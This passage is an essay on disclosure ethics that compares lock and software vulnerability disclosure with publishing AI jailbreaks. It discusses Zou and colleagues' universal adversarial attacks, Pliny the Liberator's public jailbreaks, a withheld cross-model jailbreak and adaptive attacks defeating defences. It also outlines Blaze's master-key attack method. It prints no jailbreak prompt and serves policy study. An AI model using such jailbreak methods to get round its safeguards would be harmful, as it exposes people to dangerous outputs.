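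Some finders withheld details even when full disclosure was at its most popular. In October 2001 a group at Oulu University in Finland found flaws in the way many products handled network management messages. Schneier (2002), in *Crypto-Gram*, reports that the group decided not to publish because the problem was so large, and that CERT/CC took a long time to coordinate the fix because so many vendors were involved. The number of affected products could have been a reason to publish, since more users had reason to want a warning, or to withhold, since attackers would have had more targets on the day of publication.

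### Learning from published attacks

Designers are poor judges of their own work because they have already repaired every weakness they could think of. Schneier has pointed out that anyone can invent a cipher they cannot break themselves. The only useful evidence that a design is secure is that other skilled people have tried to break it and failed, and those people need to know which attacks have worked before.

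Cryptographers have worked this way for decades. In 1997, the US standards agency NIST opened a public contest for a new encryption standard. Fifteen teams published complete designs and attacked one another's. Experts found weaknesses in one entry, Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. The winner, a Belgian design called Rijndael, became the Advanced Encryption Standard, which is still used worldwide.

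This is probably the best evidence for openness, but it applies only partly to jailbreaks. No bank was using Magenta, so breaking it in public endangered nobody. Publishing a jailbreak usually exposes a weakness in a model that people are already using.

Researchers learn more from a published jailbreak method than from a single published prompt, because they can adapt the method to new defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks got through. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A collection of old prompts is therefore a weak test, because a defence can stop all of them and still fail against an attacker who adapts.

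Released attack prompts do little to show whether a new defence is sound, and the methods that would show this are more useful to a capable attacker than the prompts are. This complicates the choice between releasing prompts, as JailbreakBench requires, and withholding them, as Maple and colleagues do.

### What researchers gave as their reasons

The best-known case of open publication in AI is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which Zou and colleagues released with their code in July 2023. They acknowledged that the material could help people obtain harmful content but thought it proper to disclose the work in full. They argued that the techniques were straightforward, that similar ones had appeared in earlier papers, and that any dedicated team would eventually have found them. Since people were already sharing jailbreaks written by hand, the researchers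 expected their release to add relatively little harm for the time being. They also wanted to make the danger clear before companies relied on such models more heavily.

The researchers told the companies that hosted the closed models before they published. They expected some of their printed examples to stop working, but they did not know whether anyone could solve the underlying problem. The paper therefore combined full technical detail with advance notice, and the case for publishing it depended mostly on the likelihood that others would rediscover the attack and on the needs of research, and hardly on a fix. In June 2026 the software writer Willison was still wondering whether Anthropic had ever solved this class of attack.

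The judgement about added harm was explicitly temporary. In 2023 a jailbroken model could tell an attacker fairly little that a search engine could not. A model that can find and exploit software flaws could help an attacker more, so anyone who cites the 2023 paper as a precedent has to make that judgement again for current models.

*From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, a post by a researcher then at the AI safety training programme MATS, starts from a similar premise but reaches a different decision. In September 2025 the researcher realised that a prompt written to produce test data for a safety project also worked, with small changes, as a universal jailbreak. Other people had already documented every technique in it, but the combination was new. The post leaves out the prompt because the researcher worried that even a general description might let someone rebuild it.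 The researcher began notifying developers that September, wherever there was a way to reach them.

The post still gives results by name for 23 models from seven companies. With the jailbreak, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, complied with all the forbidden requests in the test, while three newer Anthropic models complied with none. Buyers can use that comparison, and it gives companies that do badly a reason to be embarrassed. The researcher also encourages people in AI policy to cite such findings when arguing for minimum standards. These uses don't require the prompt, but outsiders need it, or something close to it, to check the figures, so withholding it mainly hinders other researchers.

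### Why Pliny publishes

The most prominent advocate of open publication for jailbreaks is a pseudonymous jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator, formerly Pliny the Prompter. OpenAI presented GPT-4o at about 10.30 am Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and by 2.29 pm he had posted a working jailbreak on X for anyone to copy. In *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024), VentureBeat asked him why he did such things.

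He called the public disclosure of jailbreaks "a public service" and said attacking models was the best chance of finding harmful vulnerabilities and patching them in time. He also wanted people to know what current AI could really do. His other reasons are less common in the security trade. He said he intensely dislikes being told he can't do something. He also thinks the restrictions on models block useful answers along with harmful ones, and that removing them would serve freedom of information and might make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely.

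He said that, to his knowledge, no developer had ever fully patched one of his jailbreaks. When people told him that a prompt had stopped working, a few retries or small changes of wording got it working again. If that was true, publishing the jailbreaks had not produced lasting fixes, and the case for publishing them has to rest on other grounds.

He does argue that the safeguards give false assurance. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the notes to a December 2025 podcast with Pliny and his collaborator John V, summarises their view that guardrails are "security theater". They think openly available models follow so closely behind restricted ones that locking down a model is futile, and that effort should go into securing the systems around it. On this view, a published jailbreak is useful even if the developer never repairs anything, because it shows buyers and officials that they should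 not rely on the safeguard. The argument depends on whether the safeguards are useless, and the MATS researcher's results suggest that some have become much better than others.

Pliny also objects to programmes that keep their findings private. He did not take part in a $30,000 bounty from Anthropic after a dispute partly over his demand for open data. BT6, a group of 28 hackers that he helps lead, declines work if it cannot release the data. This repeats the argument from research that other defenders learn nothing from a jailbreak when a company buys it and keeps it private.

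Like Hobbs, he gains from the attention. He told VentureBeat that he did contract work, including some testing of AI systems, and a jailbreak posted hours after a launch is good advertising for that work. According to the podcast notes, he and John V had turned down corporate jobs, so money is unlikely to be his only motive.

### The jailbreak that Pliny withheld

In July 2026 Pliny made an exception. He said he had a universal jailbreak and would withhold it for a disclosure period because of the political climate and his fear of model bans.

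By then, a ban was a realistic possibility. In June the US government had restricted Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, and AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the government also decided to restrict access to OpenAI's next model. Someone who wanted fewer limits on AI had an obvious reason not to give officials grounds for another restriction.

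He said he kept quiet because he feared how people in government would react. That fear has nothing to do with whether publication helps criminals. He could believe that every competent attacker already has an equivalent jailbreak and still make the same decision, so his decision isn't an admission that his earlier posts helped any attacker.

He concedes more of the argument about embarrassing the maker. In Schneier's account, bad publicity hurts the company until it pays for a patch. The government's response to the Fable 5 jailbreak shifted the harm to customers around the world, who lost the model while Anthropic prepared its fix. When publicity can lead to a ban, a finder who cares about access has reason to threaten publication but hold it back. A disclosure period does this, on the assumption that the developer will act on private reports.

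The argument that users may judge their own risk is weakened less. Pliny told the public that a jailbreak existed, and most users of a hosted model could not have done much with the wording. But he did put their access to the model ahead of their knowledge of its weaknesses, and Bugtraq's founders would probably have rejected that priority. Bugtraq's readers could repair their Unix machines themselves, and no government was about to shut those machines down.

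Researchers lose the most while a jailbreak is withheld, because nobody outside can check the claim. This matters because finder and developer often disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. In June, Pliny said he had got past Fable 5's safeguards by prompting several AI agents together. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) reports Anthropic's answer that the examples he posted did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. Outsiders could at least look at those examples and form a view, whereas with a withheld jailbreak they have only the finder's word, and perhaps the developer's. Research loses some time if the finder publishes later, but a finder who never publishes has adopted the closed practice that Pliny refused to join when Anthropic offered a bounty.

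## The case for keeping weaknesses within the trade

During the twentieth century many locksmiths came to reject Hobbs and Dodd's argument for making weaknesses public. In *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?*, Blaze contrasts Hobbs and Dodd's *Treatise* with a textbook on opening safe locks that Clyde Lentz and Bill Kenton printed privately in 1953. Lentz and Kenton advised readers who had mastered the skill to "destroy this book completely, so as to protect yourself and our craft".

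Blaze wonders whether locksmiths' reluctance to discuss weaknesses publicly protects the profession more than its clients. It may well protect both, and the arguments for secrecy don't depend on the locksmiths' motives.

### Why customers might be safer not knowing

Suppose a newspaper explains how any tenant in a large block of flats can make a key to every door. A dishonest tenant can use the method that evening, but honest tenants can do little to protect themselves, because the landlord owns the locks and would have to pay to change them all. Until the landlord changes them, publication has probably made the honest tenants less safe.

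Changing locks is slow. Somebody has to do it by hand, one lock at a time, as Schwartz (2003) pointed out in *Master Key Copying Revealed*, the New York Times story that made Blaze's research on master keys famous.

Published instructions are most useful to people who could not have worked out the method themselves. Schneier, an opponent of secrecy, describes how, once somebody has written an automatic tool for attacking software, anyone can use it, whatever their skill, and copies cost nothing. Simple written instructions for defeating a lock have a similar but weaker effect.

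Len Sassaman (2003), a computer security researcher who had also worked in locksmithing, made the best case for leaving the matter to professionals. In a mailing-list thread that took its title from the Times story, he reported that people in physical security generally think users are poor judges of the threats they face. The lock is rarely the weakest point of a building. Sassaman once used a coat hanger, a credit card and a pen knife to get into a Silicon Valley company while testing its defences, which included a magnetically sealed front door, a scanner that read hand shapes, and fairly secure lock cylinders.

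A manager who read about master keys and bought better cylinders for that building would have spent the money on the wrong thing. Sassaman thought a client who needs real security should hire a specialist, who will know about attacks on master keys and the other ways to break in.

### Blaze's work on master keys

Most office and apartment doors have pin-tumbler locks. These locks contain a row of small pin stacks, each cut through at a certain height. The right key lifts every stack so that the cuts line up, which lets the cylinder turn. In a master-keyed building, some or all of the stacks have a second cut, so that one set of cuts fits the door's ordinary key and another fits the master key.

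In *Cryptology and Physical Security*, Blaze (2002) gives the number of possible keys as H^P, where P is the number of stacks in the lock and H is the number of heights to which a key can lift each one. A small lock with five stacks and four heights has 4^5, or 1,024, possible keys. Each further stack multiplies that number by four, so a blind search grows exponentially with the number of stacks.

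An ordinary key makes the search easier, because the lock opens for any mixture of that key's heights and the master's. Someone with an ordinary key can therefore test each stack separately. Each stack has at most H − 1 other heights to try, so the whole search takes at most P(H − 1) tries, which is 15 for the small lock. The search now grows linearly with the number of stacks, so a sixth stack adds at most three tries, whereas it would multiply the blind search by four. Hobbs had found the same kind of weakness in Bramah's padlock when he dealt with one slider at a time.

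Cryptographers routinely ask whether an attacker can test one part of a secret key without the rest, and they reject any cipher that allows it. Blaze found that lock designers had not asked this. In the revised version of the paper, Blaze reports trying the attack, with the owners' cooperation, on ten systems in schools and businesses. The attack used less than two dollars' worth of materials, left no trace, and produced the master key every time, usually within minutes.

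The remedy costs far more because the owner has to rekey every lock and issue new keys. Locks with a separate "master ring" resist the attack, but a thief who takes one apart can work out its master key more easily than with an ordinary lock.

Blaze himself at first shared the details only with professionals. In a public notice, *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, Blaze (2003) explained that he and his employer, AT&T, had been quietly circulating them to the lock, police and security communities since the previous autumn. A private copy of the paper then leaked onto the internet, and AT&T decided that a general warning would now do more good than harm, ending the private stage after a few months. Weaknesses may not stay secret for long when they are shared with enough professionals to protect many buildings.

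### How locksmiths replied

Blaze received many angry letters. Most of the writers told him both that everyone already knew the method and that it was too dangerous to publish. Some two decades later, he recalled that he had received death threats and that a trade magazine had invited prominent locksmiths to denounce him in monthly guest editorials. Locksmiths were angry again when he wrote about safes two years after the master-key paper, although he had concluded that safes do their job fairly well. Boing Boing's *Locksmiths freak out over "Safecracking for the computer scientist"* (2005) quotes one complaint that he had abused a position of trust by "publishing trade secrets in the name of research".

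Blaze was too quick to conclude that the letters contradicted themselves by saying both that locksmiths already knew the method and that publishing it was dangerous. Every locksmith may know a method that almost no tenant does, and publishing it is then dangerous because it teaches people who didn't know it. The few writers who also said that the method could not work did contradict themselves.

Experts also disagreed about how much skill the method took. Windle's *Key Control Gains New Urgency*, a March 2003 article for building managers, quotes Clyde Roberson of the lockmaker Medeco as saying that an attacker would need some locksmithing knowledge and that it was "not that easy". But Marc Weber Tobias, a lock expert who advised police forces, told Schwartz that he had given the instructions and materials to a 15-year-old, who made a working master key. One case is limited evidence, but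 it supports the locksmiths who called the method dangerous more than those who called it difficult.

Some critics thought Blaze had exaggerated the problem. Lloyd Seliber, who taught master-key classes for the lockmaker Schlage, told Windle that locksmiths considered it one of the lesser risks of master keying. He worried more about someone having a master key copied at a shop. The programmer Bram Cohen, who said he was not defending secrecy, asked Blaze whether he had consulted a single locksmith, compared the costs of making better locks, or looked at how burglars actually break in. Blaze answered "Of course I did", but he gave no figures, and his paper has none on burglary. Without such figures, neither side could show whether a typical building owner should pay for new locks.

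### What "already known" proves

The locksmiths were right that the method was old. Seliber told Schwartz that he taught it himself and that "this has been true for 150 years". Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, wrote in his reply, *Master Key Copying Revealed*, that everyone who had taken the trade association's course on master keying knew it. Blaze conceded in his revised paper that the attack "surely is not new", and cited a 1987 message describing a similar one.

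Some of these people may have known only a related method. Sassaman had learned the technique in 1997 as a way to find an ordinary key from the master, which is of little use to a thief. Darlington's example, from a locksmiths' convention in Las Vegas, relied on comparing four or five keys from the same hotel. Blaze said he was probably the first to work out all the details and write them down. If so, he gave some readers more information than the trade's folklore would have.

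If only locksmiths knew of the weakness, the case for secrecy is stronger, because publication would create new potential offenders. But the locksmiths' silence is also harder to excuse, since they had known for decades that their customers were at risk. If burglars knew too, publication did little extra harm, but secrecy had not protected anybody. The evidence indicates that locksmiths and some students knew. Several people told Blaze that they had worked out part of the method to make a master key to their college dormitory. It is unknown how many burglars used the method.

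A locksmith could argue that the trade kept the method fairly quiet for a century without any obvious wave of burglaries. Blaze later accepted that secrecy "kind of worked" for about that long. But the attack leaves no sign of tampering, so victims and police would rarely have recognised it. The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that few people used it.

Blaze's main answer was that customers had never been told about the weakness. In his reply to Sassaman on the mailing list, Blaze (2003) argued that 100 years should have been enough to fix the problem, and that locks which resisted the attack had failed in the market because buyers did not know why they needed them. Tobias told Schwartz that even security managers were unaware of the weakness. *Most Door Locks Insecure*, a blog post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), concluded that customers need independent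 analysis because manufacturers will not tell them everything.

### Whether professionals warn their clients

Trade secrecy is much easier to defend if professionals tell their clients what they need to know. Some locksmiths did. Darlington recalled that a locksmith could show a hotel's management how insecure its locks were and, with luck, win a contract to replace them all. But these demonstrations warned only the customers a locksmith chose to approach.

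Schlage recommended protective measures to architects and builders, including patented keys whose blanks are harder to buy. Seliber said that these added only 1 to 2 percent to the cost of each door, but that builders were often told to choose the cheaper option. Most of the people who made that choice would not live or work behind the doors, so even good private advice from a professional can leave the people at risk uninformed.

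The locksmiths' response to Blaze also weakens the claim that users cannot act on knowledge of a weakness. Within about six weeks of the Times story, the trade association was using Windle's article to advise building managers to keep outside doors off the master system and use a separate master key for each floor. Managers could have used the same advice years earlier. The claim holds better for tenants, who still depended on those managers.

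A later case involved Onity's electronic locks, which protected more than four million hotel rooms. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Hotel Lock Security Vulnerability is Reminder of Government's Ambiguous Role* recounts that in 2011 a start-up co-founded by the researcher Cody Brocious licensed a flaw in the locks to a locksmith training school for $20,000. The school taught a course on defeating hotel locks, open only to people with a proven "need to know", such as police. The company that ran one of the Houston hotels that thieves later robbed said it learned of the flaw only from a magazine article about Brocious's public talk in the summer of 2012.

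Professionals had thus known about the weakness for months while at least some of the hotels had not. But publication also led to harm. Brocious released code along with the talk and gave Onity no advance warning, and within a few months burglars were stealing from rooms in Texas. Large hotel chains then began replacing the vulnerable circuit boards. The ACLU is probably right that they would not have done so without publicity, but the thefts suggest that publicity without notice was a poor way to get the boards replaced.

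### Culp against "information anarchy"

In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Microsoft's Scott Culp (2001) argued that step-by-step instructions for exploiting software vulnerabilities should stay within the profession and not be published. This was a narrower argument than his critics sometimes suggested. He accepted that finders should report vulnerabilities to the maker and, once a patch was ready, tell the public which products were affected, what an attacker could do, and how users could protect themselves. He told Lemos (2001), in *Security woes*, that he wanted self-restraint and no new laws.

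His evidence was five computer worms, including Code Red and Nimda, that had caused billions of dollars of damage in the previous year. Somebody had published instructions for exploiting every vulnerability they used. The worms used the published techniques, and in some cases the same file names and code.

Culp also denied that users needed such detail. He argued that an administrator can install a patch without knowing how the flaw works, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He also argued that publication did not spur people to act, since patches had been available before the worms appeared, some for as long as a year, and few people had installed them.

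Elias Levy (2001), the Bugtraq moderator, answered Culp's comparison with shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema by pointing out that the cinema was on fire. Schneier made the same reply and added that demonstration code is the only way for outsiders to check that a patch works. This is a good answer to the aspirin argument, because patches sometimes fail and an administrator who cannot test one has to trust the maker. But Culp was writing about the many administrators who would not run such a test.

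The five worms show that attackers copy published exploits when they can, but not how many of the worms would have appeared anyway. SQL Slammer, which struck two days after the Times story about master keys, gives some idea. David Litchfield had reported the flaw to Microsoft, waited for the patch, and then published an exploit at a security conference. In *David Litchfield talks about the SQL Worm in the Washington Post*, Litchfield (2003) confirmed that the worm's author had used his code as a template. He estimated that it had saved them about 20 minutes, because the rest of the worm showed that they could have written that part themselves.

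Litchfield had an obvious interest in a low estimate, but he also admitted that he had begun to question publishing such code. He worried that the next worm might disable emergency services and kill someone. Fisher (2003), in *To Tell or Not to Tell*, reports that Litchfield decided to carry on after hundreds of people wrote to encourage him.

The Slammer case supports Culp on users' behaviour. In *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer*, his 2010 recollection, Litchfield guessed that nine in ten of the affected database servers were unpatched before the worm and one in ten afterwards. A patch, a public warning and a working exploit had prompted few administrators to act in the six months before the attack, and most acted only after it.

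Schneier conceded two points to Culp that matter for AI. He agreed that distributing easy-to-use exploits is irresponsible and possibly criminal. He also thought it wrong to publish vulnerabilities in critical systems, such as air traffic control, when the vulnerabilities are hard to fix and exploiting them would cause serious harm.

### Information hazards and AI

A lock-picking forum post by martinnn (2007), *Hi nice to meet you. What is your business?*, quotes David Lowell of the American locksmiths' association, who compared telling the public about lock flaws to explaining how to build a nuclear bomb. The comparison greatly exaggerates the danger of a bad door lock, but it is much closer to the truth for a jailbreak that gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons.

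In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such dangers information hazards, which he defines as risks from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One type is a data hazard, where specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, is dangerous. Another is an idea hazard, where a general idea is dangerous even without the details.

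Bostrom also describes attention hazards, which can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many possible methods to sort through, and can learn from a prominent warning which ones are worth pursuing. *Fraser's Magazine* made much the same complaint about Hobbs in 1852. Attention hazards weaken the defence that a jailbreak uses only known techniques, because a finder who announces which of them works on a current model has done part of the attacker's search.

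The argument for secrecy is stronger for AI jailbreaks than it was for locks. A landlord can replace a lock after a burglary, but nobody can make people forget how to produce a weapon once a jailbreak has revealed the method. The possible harm is also so large that even a tiny share of malicious readers matters. One reader in a million misusing a method may be tolerable when it opens dormitory rooms, but not when it could start an epidemic.

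Few people need to know a jailbreak to defend themselves. Unlike Bugtraq's readers, members of the public cannot repair the product, and a jailbreak for biological questions would not help them prepare for a pathogen. The developer can repair the model, and public health agencies can prepare. Whoever finds a jailbreak could tell them privately, whereas it was never possible to privately warn the owners of millions of locks.

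These arguments apply most directly to the harmful output, because a jailbreak is a way to obtain dangerous knowledge and usually isn't dangerous knowledge itself. Once the developer of a hosted model blocks a published jailbreak, it loses most of its usefulness to attackers unless it also works on other models. For an open-weight model, a published jailbreak is nearly as permanent as the output. The case for secrecy is weak when a jailbreak produces only information that is available in any library.

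The main objection is that secrecy hides weak safeguards as well as dangerous methods. Locksmiths knew about the weakness in master-key systems for generations while customers went on buying them. AI developers could be in a similar position if, for instance, most reports reach them through bug bounties with confidentiality terms. The public would then not know how often safeguards fail, and a government deciding whether to restrict a model would depend on what the developer chose to disclose.

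This objection is strong against hiding the existence and seriousness of a jailbreak, but much weaker against hiding the prompt, because officials and buyers mainly need to know which safeguards failed, on what kind of request, and how easily. Bostrom did not think his list of hazards settled the matter in favour of secrecy. He warned that convenient exceptions could damage the fragile norm of reporting the truth, and he counted that damage as an information hazard too.

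Schneier's complaint that makers dismiss attacks they have not seen in detail also applies here. He gives the example of Niels Ferguson, who found a flaw in Intel's digital video encryption system in 2001 but did not publish it for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel maintained that the system was still secure. An independent tester could settle such a dispute over a jailbreak by repeating it in private, without releasing the prompt, as long as the developer could not choose the tester or suppress the result.

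## The case for telling the maker first and setting a deadline

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a weakness reports it privately to the company that can repair it and agrees to an embargo. In return, the company develops a fix, publicly credits the finder and often pays them. The typical embargo is 90 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures*.

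Like the locksmiths who criticised Blaze, supporters of telling the maker first want to keep the details from criminals, but only for about as long as a repair should take. Many also share Schneier's doubt that makers will hurry without a threat, so the finder sets a publication date at the start and keeps to it even if the maker has done nothing. A maker that wants to release a fix before the bad publicity has to finish by that date.

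### One report from start to finish

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, publishes the dates of its cases. According to its *Reporting Transparency*, the team reported three flaws in the PowerVR family of graphics processors to their designer, Imagination, on 27 February 2026.

Google Project Zero (2019) sets out the team's rules, last updated in July 2025. The first report contains a detailed technical description and states the deadline, which in this case was 28 May. Within about a week the team tells the public which maker has received a report, for which product, and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details at that stage.

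Imagination fixed two of the flaws on 22 May, after 84 days. When a maker meets the deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days before it publishes the details, so users have time to install the fix. The wait for these two flaws ended on 21 June.

The third flaw was still open on 28 May. Project Zero can allow up to 14 extra days, but only if the maker commits to releasing a fix within them. Imagination fixed this flaw on 8 June, 101 days after the report. Even when a fix is late, the details come out no later than 120 days after the report, which here meant 27 June.

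Project Zero's list also has a column for the date the fix first reached a user's device. The entry is "Unknown" for all three flaws. Imagination sells designs to other companies, which have to build the fix into their own products before any user can install it. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". The early public notice is mainly for those other companies, so that they know a fix is coming and can ask about it.

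Disclosure is harder when several makers must each write a fix. The first to release one may expose the others, because attackers can study the update and look for the same flaw in other products. In *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, Christey and Wysopal (2002) recommended using a coordinator in such cases. The coordinator, often a well-known third party such as CERT/CC, works out which other makers' products have the flaw, settles disputes about it and arranges a publication date with everyone involved.

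Embargoes are usually longer when a flaw affects several makers. Project Zero waited 216 days before publishing Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors from several companies. That was the longest of the ten extensions it had granted in about 2,100 cases. It normally refuses to share its reports with other affected organisations, because it has seen sharing lead to leaks, slower fixes and arbitrary choices about whom to include.

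The finder stops waiting much sooner if a maker does not answer. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019), the Swiss security firm modzero publishes immediately if a maker ignores several messages in the first 14 days. Rapid7 (2022), another security company, tells CERT/CC after 15 days in every case and publishes after 60. Christey and Wysopal wanted the finder to bring in a coordinator first and then announce the flaw jointly, partly because a maker may take a well-known organisation more seriously than a stranger.

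If a maker says it will not fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes the details straight away, reasoning that there is no reason to keep the flaw secret if the maker does not regard it as a security problem. This discourages makers from dismissing a report to avoid the work of fixing the flaw.

### From a clearing house to a deadline

CERT/CC provided the intermediary, the first part of the arrangement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave credit this system with preventing any single maker from suppressing a finding indefinitely. That was probably not true at first, because CERT/CC waited for the maker's fix before publishing its advisories. It adopted its own 45-day limit in October 2000.

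By then a pseudonymous researcher, Rain Forest Puppy (2000), had proposed rules for finders in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*. He told the Bugtraq mailing list that makers kept complaining "we were never given a chance", or appealing to an unwritten standard of a certain number of days' notice. He wrote down how much notice he would give and invited others to copy him.

The first version of rain forest puppy's disclosure policy gave a maker two days to make contact and a further five before publication. After more than 400 suggestions, he replaced it with *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*. This gave a maker five working days to reply and then required an update at least every five working days. *RFPolicy v2.0* gave finders a clear rule for dealing with silence, but it set no time limit for the fix, so a maker that kept in touch and gave plausible reasons could stall for months.

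Rain Forest Puppy also asked makers to credit the finder, as academics credit earlier research. He strongly discouraged payment because it could look like extortion. He thought partial warnings were futile, since other researchers would soon find the flaw and might not follow his rules. Once any part of a report became public, he wanted all of it published.

Christey and Wysopal's 2002 draft added duties for the makers. According to eWeek's *Security Proposal in Jeopardy*, it grew out of a Microsoft conference in November 2001, soon after Culp's essay on "information anarchy". A maker had to confirm receipt of a report within seven days, and was expected to send weekly updates and try to fix the flaw within 30 days. If it could not, it had to give specific reasons. It also had to credit any finder who had followed the process, and it could ask the finder to withhold technical details for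 up to 30 more days while customers installed the fix.

Christey (2002), in *it's all about timing*, said that RFPolicy was excellent and the basis for much of the draft, but that it concentrated on researchers. The 30 days were partly guesswork, and Christey admitted in the same discussion that there were no good statistics on how long makers needed. Christey pointed to a recent flaw in zlib, compression software that many companies had built into their products, where coordinating the repair had surely taken more than a day.

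The two submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. They withdrew it, Christey explained that December, because many people in its security group doubted that the organisation should adopt rules for "human practices". The draft never became an official standard, but later policies have much the same steps.

Christey and Wysopal used "responsible" to mean only that people followed a formal, repeatable process, but eWeek reports that much of the criticism was about this definition. Microsoft switched to "coordinated" in 2010, which suggests that the maker has to cooperate too. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters*, finders "must" obey the law but only "should" contact the maker before publication.

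For more than a decade before 2014, Google's researchers let makers choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. When Google set up Project Zero in 2014, it gave every maker a fixed deadline. Google calls the older practice "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", but most people now use that term for arrangements with a deadline as well.

Project Zero has changed its rule several times. It introduced the 14-day extension in 2015, after cases such as one in which a maker's monthly update was due two days after the deadline. In 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days even when a fix arrived early, hoping for more thorough fixes and wider installation, as Security Magazine reported. The following year it switched to the current rule of waiting 30 days after a fix. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* describes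 this change as a cushion for businesses. The early public notices began as a trial in July 2025 and were still appearing in November 2026.

By Google's count, makers have met the deadline in more than 95% of cases. Google itself sometimes misses the deadline. Of the six overdue reports on Project Zero's list on 3 November 2026, five concerned Google's Pixel phones or Android software, and two of those five dated from 17 March.

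### Paying for reports

Bug bounties gave finders a financial reason to tell the maker first. Netscape offered rewards for flaws in its web browser in 1995, but the idea spread slowly, and Microsoft did not start its first programme until 2013. Payment attracts finders who don't want public credit, and gives them an alternative to selling the flaw to someone who would exploit it. To be paid, finders also have to accept the maker's terms.

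Some bounty terms remove the deadline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who found that non-disclosure agreements have become common in software bounties and begun to erode coordinated disclosure. They quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, asking why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Some AI developers' bounties have similar terms, and Anthropic's bars participants from discussing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent.

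A maker has a fair reason to want silence while it works on a fix. Once users have installed the fix, that reason is gone, and continuing to ban publication mostly protects the maker's reputation. A ban also takes away the finder's threat to publish, so the public could end up worse off than if the finder had reported the flaw without payment and set a publication date.

Bounties can also slow repairs. Petridou describes a disclosure to RIPE NCC, the organisation that allocates internet addresses in Europe and nearby regions. The reports covered several of its services and went through a general-purpose bounty process, in which technical context may pass through several stages before reaching the people who can act on it. This contributed to delays in confirming the flaws and paying the researcher.

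### Critics of embargoes

Advocates of full disclosure object that an embargo leaves users unknowingly exposed to any attacker who has already found the flaw. Google acknowledges that attackers find or buy the same flaws as its own researchers often enough that it has to take this into account.

Google's answer is to shorten the embargo from 90 days to seven when there is evidence that attackers are already using a flaw. This is sensible, but somebody first has to notice the attacks, and skilled attackers try to avoid detection.

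The early notices help users less, because someone who learns that Windows has an unfixed flaw can do very little about it. Willis himself says that nobody should be surprised that a flaw exists. A useful warning would have to name the feature to switch off, which would also tell attackers where to look. So the embargo puts some users at risk. The case for it is that publishing at once would usually put more users at risk, since every attacker would have the details before anyone had a fix.

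Users can also be exposed after the embargo ends. Christey and Wysopal warned makers and customers not to assume that withholding details would prevent an exploit, because attackers study updates. Google gives this as a reason for publishing details 30 days after the fix. By then determined attackers probably know the details, while defenders, who cannot analyse every update, may still need them.

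### Critics of deadlines

Makers object that publishing a flaw before there is a fix helps attackers exploit it. Microsoft's *A shared responsibility* (2026) says that uncoordinated releases of exploit code for unpatched flaws are "never justifiable". Taken literally, this might rule out publishing even after a maker has ignored a report for 90 days, which would leave finders unable to put pressure on a maker that refused to act.

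Google replies that the few flaws it publishes before a fix is available make little difference to attackers in the short term. A Project Zero report usually covers one flaw, and a real attack often has to combine several. Anyone skilled enough to do the remaining work could probably have found another way in. The fix also tends to arrive soon after the missed deadline.

That reply is plausible for difficult flaws, but Google concedes that some flaws take very little extra work to exploit and that attackers wait for those. AI models that write exploits weaken the reply further, because they reduce the skill and time needed to turn a technical description into an attack. The reduction will vary by flaw, so a single rule for every report looks harder to defend than it did when Google wrote its reply.

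Deadlines can also lead to bad fixes. Christey and Wysopal noted that a maker under pressure may release a fix without enough testing and so damage more systems than it protects. They expected 30 days to be too short for some design flaws and for products with many versions. Finders now use longer deadlines, which partly address this problem.

Deadlines can also put finders who don't set them at a disadvantage. Google acknowledges that some makers deal with Project Zero's reports first and leave others waiting. It hopes that makers will rank flaws by seriousness once more researchers set deadlines. But a maker with more reports than its staff can handle would still miss some deadlines, and it would need another way to decide which flaws to fix first.

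### The Microsoft releases of 2026

Between early April and mid-May 2026, a researcher calling himself Nightmare Eclipse published six vulnerabilities in Microsoft products, with exploit code and without warning Microsoft. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash* reports that attackers used at least three of them, including one that disables Microsoft's Defender antivirus program. This is good evidence for giving makers a head start, at least when the finder has a finished exploit.

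Microsoft closed the researcher's accounts on its reporting portal and on GitHub, the code-sharing site it owns, where he had posted the exploits. But in its statement of 27 May, it promised to welcome reports from anyone "regardless of past interactions". It also said that its Digital Crimes Unit would bring cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity".

Many security researchers took this as a threat to prosecute people who publish flaws. Notebookcheck's *Microsoft faces security community backlash over Nightmare Eclipse* notes that three of the six flaws still had no patch at that point. On 1 June Microsoft said it did not intend to act against people for conducting or publishing security research. Nightmare Eclipse suggested that the company had already taken legal action against him.

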